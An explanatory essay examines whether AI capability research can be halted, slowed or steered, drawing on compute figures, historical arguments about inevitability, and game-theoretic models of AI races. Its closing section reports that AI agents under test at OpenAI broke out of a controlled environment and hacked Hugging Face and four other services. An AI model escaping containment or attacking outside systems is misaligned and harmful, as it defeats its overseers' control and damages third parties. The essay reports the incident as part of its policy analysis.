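# Why AI capability research is hard to restrain

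## What it would mean to restrain AI research

Capability research is research whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. Restraint means any deliberate limit on that research, whoever sets it. People have argued since at least 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the case, that no such limit can hold. They say that too many developers compete, that methods spread too easily, and that if one person or country declines to do the work, someone else will. Some AI developers argue the same today. Whether they are right depends partly on what a modern AI system consists of and who can build one, because that determines what a limit would have to restrict.

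### What goes into a frontier model

The systems in question are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code, solve mathematical problems and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. A follower reaches a capability after another developer has shown it. Both need computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people. Gathering enough of these to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

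The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical strength called a weight. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most compute, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but no particular purpose. In post-training, developers prepare it for use by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the rest. Until about 2024, most improvement came from bigger models and more data in pre-training. Since then, more of it has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

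Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calculates that about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its full speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. Eight billion people each doing one operation a second would need about five billion years to do as many.

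That figure is an outsider's guess at the size of Anthropic's Mythos model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of weights, the size of the dataset or the length of training for several of their largest recent models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A run one year further along that trend would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A recent frontier run therefore uses somewhere between 10²⁶ and a few times 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, but PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026)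 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on the size of a single run would still allow many of the smaller experiments in which researchers try out new methods.

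OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, is the fullest recent account of training data. The company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anyone with a web crawler can collect much of this. The rest includes conversations from ChatGPT users who had not opted out, material from partner organisations, examples of office work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals, and synthetic data from its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6. A newcomer has no users or earlier models to draw on.

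Algorithms are the methods of training, which cover how to lay out the network, adjust its weights, and balance the size of the model against the amount of data. A better method reaches the same capability with less training compute, and researchers usually express its value as the factor by which it reduces that compute. Data and algorithms are hard to tell apart in practice. In a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, Anson Ho suspects that much of what the field calls algorithmic progress is really better data, though he is not sure the numbers support this. People have to find either kind of improvement and make it work at scale.

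### The trained model and the know-how behind it

At the end of training, a developer has a file containing the model's weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3 model online for anyone to download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, its weights), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

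Running a model costs more than copying it, but far less than training it. Kimi K3 needs a server rather than a laptop; the page that carries Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description lists a Dell machine with Nvidia B300 chips. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, a comparable Chinese model, according to a secondary source, 4o4 AI's *DeepSeek V4*. These costs add up for a company with around a billion users. Epoch AI attributes about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 to serving its products. But someone who wants a capable model for one purpose, good or bad, needs far less compute.

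Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

Know-how is the knowledge needed to build a capable system, and diffusion is its spread from those who had it first. A model's weights are the most finished form of know-how, because anyone with the file can use the model and train it further without understanding how to make the next one.

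People can learn more from written methods (papers, technical reports, code), and any number of them can read these at once, but developers can also withhold them. In the count Stanford HAI uses, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and only four with code under an open-source licence.

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and written instructions do not fully convey it. An engineer who has managed several large training runs to completion may recognise a failure early without being able to write down a rule for spotting it. Tacit knowledge spreads when people who have it change jobs or countries, or when others work beside them. The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, though the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.

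A measure against one kind of diffusion may do nothing about another. Guards and encryption can keep a thief from stealing a model's weights, but they do not stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor. They also do not prevent distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without access to its weights.

### Where capability research ends

The definition of capability research depends on the research's "main effect", which people disagree about. People usually contrast capability research with safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Pre-training a model with ten times the compute is clearly capability research, and testing whether a finished model will help a novice make a weapon is clearly safety research.

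Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify as safety or capability research. People judge a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer and penalises the kind they do not. A developer can use this for safety, by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. The same procedure teaches a base model, which merely continues whatever text it receives, to follow instructions and give useful answers, which makes it a far better product. Researchers can therefore accurately call the technique a safety advance, because it brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want, or a capability advance, because it made models worth buying and brought in money for larger ones. Measuring the technique alone will not settle which effect is the main one.

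Most proposals to restrain capability research exempt safety research, or hope to speed it up, so somebody has to decide which work is which. Brockman said that much of GPT-6 Astra's compute "goes into safety and alignment" (alignment being the effort to make a system pursue what its developers intend), but outsiders cannot check how he drew the line. OpenAI says in its training summary that its specialised models generate synthetic data for safety as well as for reasoning and coding, so the two kinds of work share tools as well as methods. A developer under a limit would have a strong incentive to count as much of its work as possible as safety research. I think the distinction still has some use, since the clear cases include the largest training runs, but a rule that relied on it would need somebody other than the developer to apply it.

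### Halting, slowing and steering

Restraining AI capability research can mean halting, slowing or steering it. A halt ends the research, at least above some level of capability. Slowing it makes the same capabilities arrive later. Steering it changes which capabilities developers build, or what safeguards come with them, whatever the pace. People who argue about restraint often confuse the three, and so treat a good argument against a halt as an argument against any limit.

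If every American developer had stopped work at the start of 2025, research near the frontier would have continued without them. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. This is good evidence that one country cannot halt the field alone, but it does not show how fast DeepSeek would have progressed without American models to follow.

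Slowing AI research can delay large training runs even if a halt fails and every developer keeps working. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises 25-fold in two years. If a limit on chips held growth to 2.5-fold a year, the same rise would take about three and a half years, so runs of that size would come about eighteen months later. Better algorithms would offset part of the delay in capability. How large a part is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether slowing is worthwhile.

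Steering AI research does not have to slow it. For example, developers can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge from the training data, which changes what a model learns without shrinking the training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. These developers did not stop their work or obviously slow it down. Steering has its own weaknesses, such as the ease of removing safeguards from open-weight models, but a determined competitor in another country does not by itself undermine it.

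The effect of restraint also depends on who imposes it, so if one researcher resigns and nothing changes, that is little evidence of what a treaty would do. A researcher controls only their own labour and what they choose to tell others. A company can decline to train a model, keep its weights closed or stop publishing its methods, but it may not control its supply of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their hardware from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A state can bind every company on its territory, which gives some states more influence than others. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A group of states can close the gaps between their jurisdictions if they agree on terms and can check each other's compliance.

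### Who does the research now

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities alone produced one, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. Stanford HAI counts 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and no more than one from any other country. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. These counts come from a list that Epoch AI's staff curate by hand, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact totals.

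Compute gives a second view of the same concentration. Epoch AI estimates how much the five leading American developers had at their disposal at the end of 2025, taking the Nvidia H100 chip as the unit:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
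| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the two counts are comparable, five companies use more than a third of the world's AI compute. Their spending is still rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

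Chinese developers have less computing capacity than American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, release their models' weights, whereas most leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models. Across all countries, the most common form of release in 2025 was access through the developer's own servers, used for 45 of the 95 models, followed by unrestricted open weights.

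Universities now contribute mainly through papers and the people they train. Tsinghua and Stanford each built 26 notable models over the past decade, the most of any university, but few academic groups can pay for a frontier training run today. China's position is also strongest in publication. It leads the world in the number of AI papers and in citations, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

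## The argument that AI research cannot be stopped

The claim that nobody can stop AI research long predates today's AI systems. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might be technically impossible, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. But he wrote that if it could happen, it would, even if every government in the world were in "deadly fear" of it.

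Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors, so a government that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument is stronger against a ban by one country than against a ban by all countries. If every government banned an advance, only a government that cheated or a group that hid from its own authorities could get it first, and Vinge did not explain how either would do so.

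Vinge thought people had some influence over the outcome, even though he ruled out a halt. He wrote that because people start the process, they have some freedom to set its initial conditions, although they may not know which nudge is the right one. He suggested putting more effort into tools that extend human intelligence, such as better interfaces and teams of people and computers. He was less hopeful about building rules into the machines, because he expected strict rules to make machines less able and competition to favour unrestricted ones.

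### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, shared Vinge's fears but drew the opposite conclusion. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, called for the "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (which for him included intelligent machines) by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally as a precedent. He expected verification to be difficult but possible. It would require inspecting commercial work on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to adopt a code of ethics and blow the whistle on violations, even at high personal cost.

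Joy's reason for alarm makes his remedy harder to carry out. Nuclear weapons required rare materials, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, and people can copy knowledge freely. If he was right, inspectors would have little to look for. That may be true when people run open-weight AI models, but training a frontier model requires chips, which are much harder to hide than knowledge.

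The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, thought broad relinquishment was neither feasible nor desirable. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called giving up technological advance "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also doubted that a ban would have a clear target, because nanotechnology grew out of a trend towards miniaturisation across all technology, and many separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where less responsible people, such as terrorists, would carry it on. It would also lead to deaths, because the research that could produce a new pathogen also produces cancer treatments.

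But Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying devices would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how broad a field people should give up. Kurzweil opposed halting whole fields and wanted to steer them instead.

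Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, focused on enforcement. It argued that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly watch every company, government and hidden group. It added that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". That may be a good reason not to enforce a limit, but it doesn't show that states couldn't enforce one. People who say that AI research cannot be stopped often partly mean that stopping it would require too much sacrifice, which is a separate claim and needs different evidence.

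### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) put the idea of inevitability more carefully in *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease". He argued that society may neglect a line of research for a long time, but science and instruments in general keep improving. In the end the neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough, or someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route.

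The condition concerns development in general, so every country could stop AI research and still satisfy it, as long as work on computers, mathematics and the brain continued. If the conjecture is true, somebody would build advanced AI anyway, perhaps much later.

Bostrom described two ways his conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A ban on advanced AI that held forever would make the conjecture false in the second way, so using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would assume what is in dispute.

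The conjecture also includes no date, so a delay of fifty years is consistent with it. Bostrom wrote that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. He allowed that a reader might find the underlying idea plausible without thinking the conjecture strictly true. Even someone who fully accepts the conjecture would need further reasons to think that governments can't slow or steer AI research.

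### Six premises

None of these writers set the argument out step by step. Put together from their statements and later versions, it has six premises:

1. Enough actors want the capability to keep working towards it.
2. Know-how spreads from those who have it first.
3. The other means, chiefly chips, money and data, become widely available.
4. Others make good the work of any researcher who refuses or leaves.
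5. No state or group of states can enforce a limit.
6. No awareness campaign, meaning an organised effort to change outcomes by telling people about a risk, can change any of this.

Different combinations support different conclusions.

| What someone accepts | What follows |
|---|---|
| Actors want the capability | People will keep trying, whether or not they succeed |
| Actors want it, and others replace lost researchers | One researcher's refusal does not stop the work |
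| Actors want it, know-how spreads, and the other means become available | One developer's abstention does not keep the capability from appearing |
| The same, and no state can enforce a limit | Governments cannot halt the research as things stand |
| All six | No government, profession or public movement can halt it |

Discussions of how technology spreads usually focus on ideas, so the availability of chips and money is easy to overlook. Many physicists understand roughly how a fission bomb works, but they cannot build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. Similarly, if every frontier developer published its training methods, the number of organisations able to use them would still depend on how many had the chips. The spread of know-how gives many actors the capability only if chips and money spread too, or if better algorithms reduce how much of them a developer needs.

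The premise about enforcement can mean either that states are unable to enforce a limit or that they are unwilling to. They might be unable to because small training runs are hard to detect or because a rival state refuses to cooperate. They might be unwilling to because their governments believe AI will make their countries richer or safer, but governments can change their minds about that. If states are merely unwilling, the argument depends heavily on the claim that campaigns change nothing.

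Even together, the six premises would show only that AI research cannot be stopped. The claim that nobody can slow it is much stronger, because it requires showing that limits do not even delay the research. Laws against theft do not end theft, but they make it rarer and riskier. The claim that nobody can steer the research would require showing that the capability will arrive in the same form and with the same safeguards whatever anyone does.

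### The arithmetic of unanimity

A shorter version of the argument relies on the number of developers. A voluntary halt works only if every capable developer abstains. If each of *n* developers independently abstains with probability *p*, the probability that they all abstain is *pⁿ*, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

| Number of developers | All abstain, if each does with probability 0.9 | All abstain, if each does with probability 0.99 |
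|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

For thirty developers deciding independently to have an even chance of all abstaining, each would have to abstain with a probability of about 0.977. Repeated decisions reduce the chance of universal restraint just as additional developers do. Ten developers who each reconsider once a year make thirty choices in three years. If those choices are also independent, and each has a 0.9 probability of abstention, the chance that nobody proceeds is about 0.04, the same as for thirty developers who each choose once.

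These figures assume that developers decide independently, but a common rule would influence all of them at once. Suppose there is an even chance that governments adopt a law that all thirty developers expect them to enforce, and that the law raises each developer's probability of abstaining from 0.9 to 0.99. The chance that all thirty abstain is 0.74 with the law and 0.04 without it, which averages to about 0.39. That is roughly nine times the chance when there is no prospect of a law.

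A shared supplier has a larger effect. If all thirty need chips from a single manufacturer, and there is a 0.9 probability that it refuses to supply large training runs, then the chance that nobody proceeds is at least 0.9, however many developers there are. TSMC holds a similar position in the manufacture of leading AI chips, although developers can still train on the millions of chips they already have.

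Dependence between developers can also work against restraint. A developer that expects its rivals to proceed has less reason to hold back, as models of AI races describe. So the calculation shows how fragile separate promises are, but not whether an enforced limit would hold. It also leaves out timing. If one small developer defects from a halt and the other twenty-nine comply, the capability may still arrive years later than it would have without the halt.

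### Why good intentions are not enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that some developer can go ahead when others hold back even if none of them is greedy or reckless. In the paper's model, any of several agents can take an action that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, but none knows the action's true value. Each estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is really harmful, the agent with the most optimistic error is the most likely to take it, and adding agents makes an extreme error more likely. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

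Let *q* be the probability that one agent mistakes the harmful action for a good one. With *N* agents, the probability that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*. The term (1 − *q*)*ᴺ* is the unanimity calculation again, this time giving the probability that every agent abstains. If the action's true value is −1 and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, *q* is about 0.16. At least one agent then proceeds about half the time with four agents and 82% of the time with ten.

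The model also leaves out the profit that AI developers stand to make from going ahead, so it probably understates how often one of them would. On the other hand, it assumes that agents ignore what the others do. The discussion under *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, focuses on this assumption. A developer that sees nine capable rivals decline a project has some evidence that its own estimate is too high. This helps only when rivals visibly decline, because seeing them all go ahead suggests that the project is worth pursuing.

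Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, most of which replace separate decisions with a joint one. The agents can defer to a law or hold a majority vote, which in effect follows the median estimate rather than the most optimistic one. They can also agree on a moratorium, as American microbiologists did in 1974 for research on recombinant DNA. Agents who cannot communicate can still raise their own standards for acting. In one of the paper's examples, an agent acting alone should proceed on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should proceed only if its estimate is above 1.

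The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action, as when a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. This makes ambitious agreements on AI harder to reach, but it can also make frontier training harder. If a developer needs five firms to provide its chips, buildings and power, cannot replace any of them, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9, then all five agree with probability 0.59.

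Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge, as an objection to their own proposal, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites the concession against them. The dispute is about whether groups should restrain their most optimistic members, and a voluntary halt with many participants remains likely to fail whichever side is right.

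### How many people a strategy needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, classified strategies against global risks by how much cooperation they require. Unanimous strategies fail if one person or small group defects, and he considered them unworkable. Majoritarian strategies need most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or an electorate. These sometimes succeed, but only with enormous effort and some luck, and he warned that history books tend to leave out the great majority of movements, which had no impact. Local strategies need enough talent, determination and money in one place for a particular task. Yudkowsky thought these the most plausible in ordinary circumstances, because raising a hundred million dollars is difficult but far easier than changing world politics.

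How much agreement a goal requires depends on who can compel whom. A worldwide halt is a unanimous strategy if it relies on every developer's consent. If a few states can bind their own companies and withhold chips from everyone else, it needs political majorities in those states instead, though it may still fail. Someone who says a halt is impossible because one developer will always defect is assuming there is no enforcement.

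### Objections to inevitability

Historians and sociologists of technology have long argued about technological determinism. The term covers several claims, including that technology shapes society and that technology develops along its own path whatever people choose, and one can be true without the others. The political scientist Allan Dafoe separated these claims in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and argued that determinists and their critics may both be right at different scales. A historian looking closely sees engineers, managers and officials making choices that could have gone differently. Over centuries and across many societies, those choices matter less, because military and economic competition rewards groups that adopt effective technologies and weakens those that do not.

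Dafoe's mechanism is Vinge's argument with its conditions stated. It works through competition, so it should be weaker where states have agreed to limit how they compete. It also works over long periods, so someone can consistently believe that advanced AI will almost certainly exist by 2200 and that governments have a real choice about whether it exists by 2030.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, objected that many people who thought AI might kill everyone had hardly considered building it more slowly. She listed valuable technologies that societies have delayed or declined to pursue, and argued that coordination does not usually require anything like a world government. She also questioned whether developers are in a race at all, since there is no benefit in being first to build a system that destroys its maker. Her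 examples are good evidence that people do not always build whatever is profitable and possible, but they are less informative about AI, where the expected advantage may be larger than in most of her cases.

Some critics also argue that believing AI development is inevitable helps to make it so. A developer that is sure others will build a system anyway sees little point in abstaining, and may decide to try to build it first. Sam Altman reasoned this way in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, before they founded OpenAI. For this reason, even some people who worry about an arms race are wary of talking about it. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a forum post in favour of cooperation between governments, warns that popularising the idea could "accelerate the race". The effect could be large. If a belief in inevitability lowered each developer's probability of abstaining from 0.9 to 0.7,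 the chance that ten independent developers all abstained would drop from 0.35 to 0.03.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a belief may encourage an outcome and still be accurate. Developers have commercial reasons to continue and governments have military ones, whether or not they think AI research is inevitable. If those reasons are strong enough, a developer that stops in the hope that others will too falls behind. Defenders can also answer Grace that the technologies on her list offered less to whoever went first, or that some of them have only been delayed. But defenders who give the second answer concede a good deal, because they accept that people managed to slow those technologies.

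## Whether competition forces every developer to continue

A developer may gain from continuing no matter what its rivals do, in which case a promise from them to stop only makes continuing more rewarding. Or it may prefer that everyone stop, and continue only because it expects its rivals to continue. In that case, a credible promise from them to stop could be enough to make it stop too. People who say that competition forces AI developers to continue rarely specify which of these situations they mean.

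### Two payoff tables

In a simple model, two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to stop or continue. If both stop, each earns 6 points from the models it already sells. If only one continues, it earns 10, while the other loses customers and earns 2. If both continue, competition reduces their earnings to 4 each. Whenever at least one continues, there is also a 1% chance that a new model causes a disaster, which would take 100 points from each developer, whichever of them caused it. This expected loss of 1 point each is subtracted from every outcome except the one where both stop. In each cell of the table, A's points come first.

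| Disaster probability 1% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A continues** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

Developer A does better by continuing, whether developer B stops (9 rather than 6) or continues (3 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this picture, which they attribute to people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They argue that racing may bring less than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race too.

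If the probability of disaster is 6%, the payoffs change.

| Disaster probability 6% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B stops, A now does better by stopping too. If B continues, A still does better by continuing, because stopping would lose it customers without removing the danger. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes: either both developers stop or both continue. Each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

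With these invented numbers, getting ahead alone is worth 4 points more than stopping together, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the probability of disaster passes 4%. A bigger prize raises that threshold. A developer might expect 13 points from getting ahead if it thinks the leader's AI will speed up the leader's research and preserve its lead. A 6% risk of disaster would then be too small to deter it, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

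Developers act on their own estimates of the danger, which can differ. If A puts it at 6% and B at 1%, B continues regardless of what A does, and A continues too because it expects this. A single confident developer can therefore keep a cautious one going. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford a frontier model today, though, so the estimates of a handful of companies matter most.

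Two developers who agree about the danger still need some trust in each other to stop. If both put the danger at 6%, A should stop only if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. At 5%, A needs to think there is about a two-thirds chance that B will stop, and at 10%, a one-quarter chance is enough.

This argument assumes that a second developer adds no danger. If racing makes both developers careless, and the probability of disaster rises from 6% with one developer to 9% with two, A does better by stopping even when B continues (−4 against −5). Competition therefore doesn't force a developer to continue if the developer believes its own participation would add that much risk.

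*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) replaces the single choice with a continuous one, in which two firms adjust their speed over time. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low and the firms discount future profits in a certain way, both race forever. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing (going only as fast as safety allows) are both equilibria, so neither firm gains by changing course alone. Higher risk, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour pacing. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can go, so funding safety research would not by itself end a race.

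Rivalry is only part of a developer's reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience for profits, the harm that one firm's risks do to others, and the contest itself. An impatient firm would have some reason to rush even without competitors.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race is about how careful the racers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a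 disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

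Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both teams know both numbers, and enmity is 1. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it would drop all its precautions for a chance of winning, which would raise its score to 1.1. To match that score, the stronger team can keep a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Halving the enmity lets the stronger team raise its safety to 0.8, which lowers its score to 0.7. The weaker team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.4, but that would give it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 1. If it lets the stronger team win, it has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.4 on average, so the weaker team gains nothing by cutting its safety. The chance of disaster falls to 20%, although neither team's capability has changed. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided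 by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors also give formulas for the average risk across all possible capabilities. With µ at 2, they produce these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
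| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

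Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams in their model are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that discovers a rival close behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a seemingly opposite result from earlier work, that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The difference is that the teams in the model have no agreement to keep, so information only shows them when cutting corners would give them an advantage. Firms trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to know whether the others are keeping to it.

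The results depend on several strong assumptions. One is that a single winner takes the whole prize. That does not describe the market of September 2026, when Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's best model at 166 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It might describe a race to build AI that rapidly improves itself. Two other assumptions are that precautions always slow a developer down and that a disaster ruins everybody. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a developer that skips precautions may lose its own gains while its rivals keep theirs, which gives developers a selfish reason to be careful.

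The model's most important assumption for the question of restraint is that somebody always builds the AI. Teams choose how safely to race but can't decline to race, so the model is evidence that competition erodes precautions but no evidence that it prevents anyone from stopping. The behaviour of actual companies is more informative about whether developers can stop.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

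Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists safeguards the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

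The change did not stop or start any research, but it is the clearest evidence in any company's own rules for the premise that competition forces developers to continue. Anthropic had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and it replaced that promise with one that depends on how close they are. Such a condition would rarely apply in a close race. When the best models of the two leading companies are two points apart on an index, neither company can easily claim a significant lead.

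The old pledge looks more useful in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. If one company is sure to stop at a certain level of danger, a rival that also fears the danger can stop without falling behind. The pledge might have given other developers confidence that Anthropic would stop. But a company that keeps such a promise while its rivals continue gets the worst outcome in either table, and Anthropic had no way to make its rivals stop.

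### The training pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI responded by suspending some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company cited both the hack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules.

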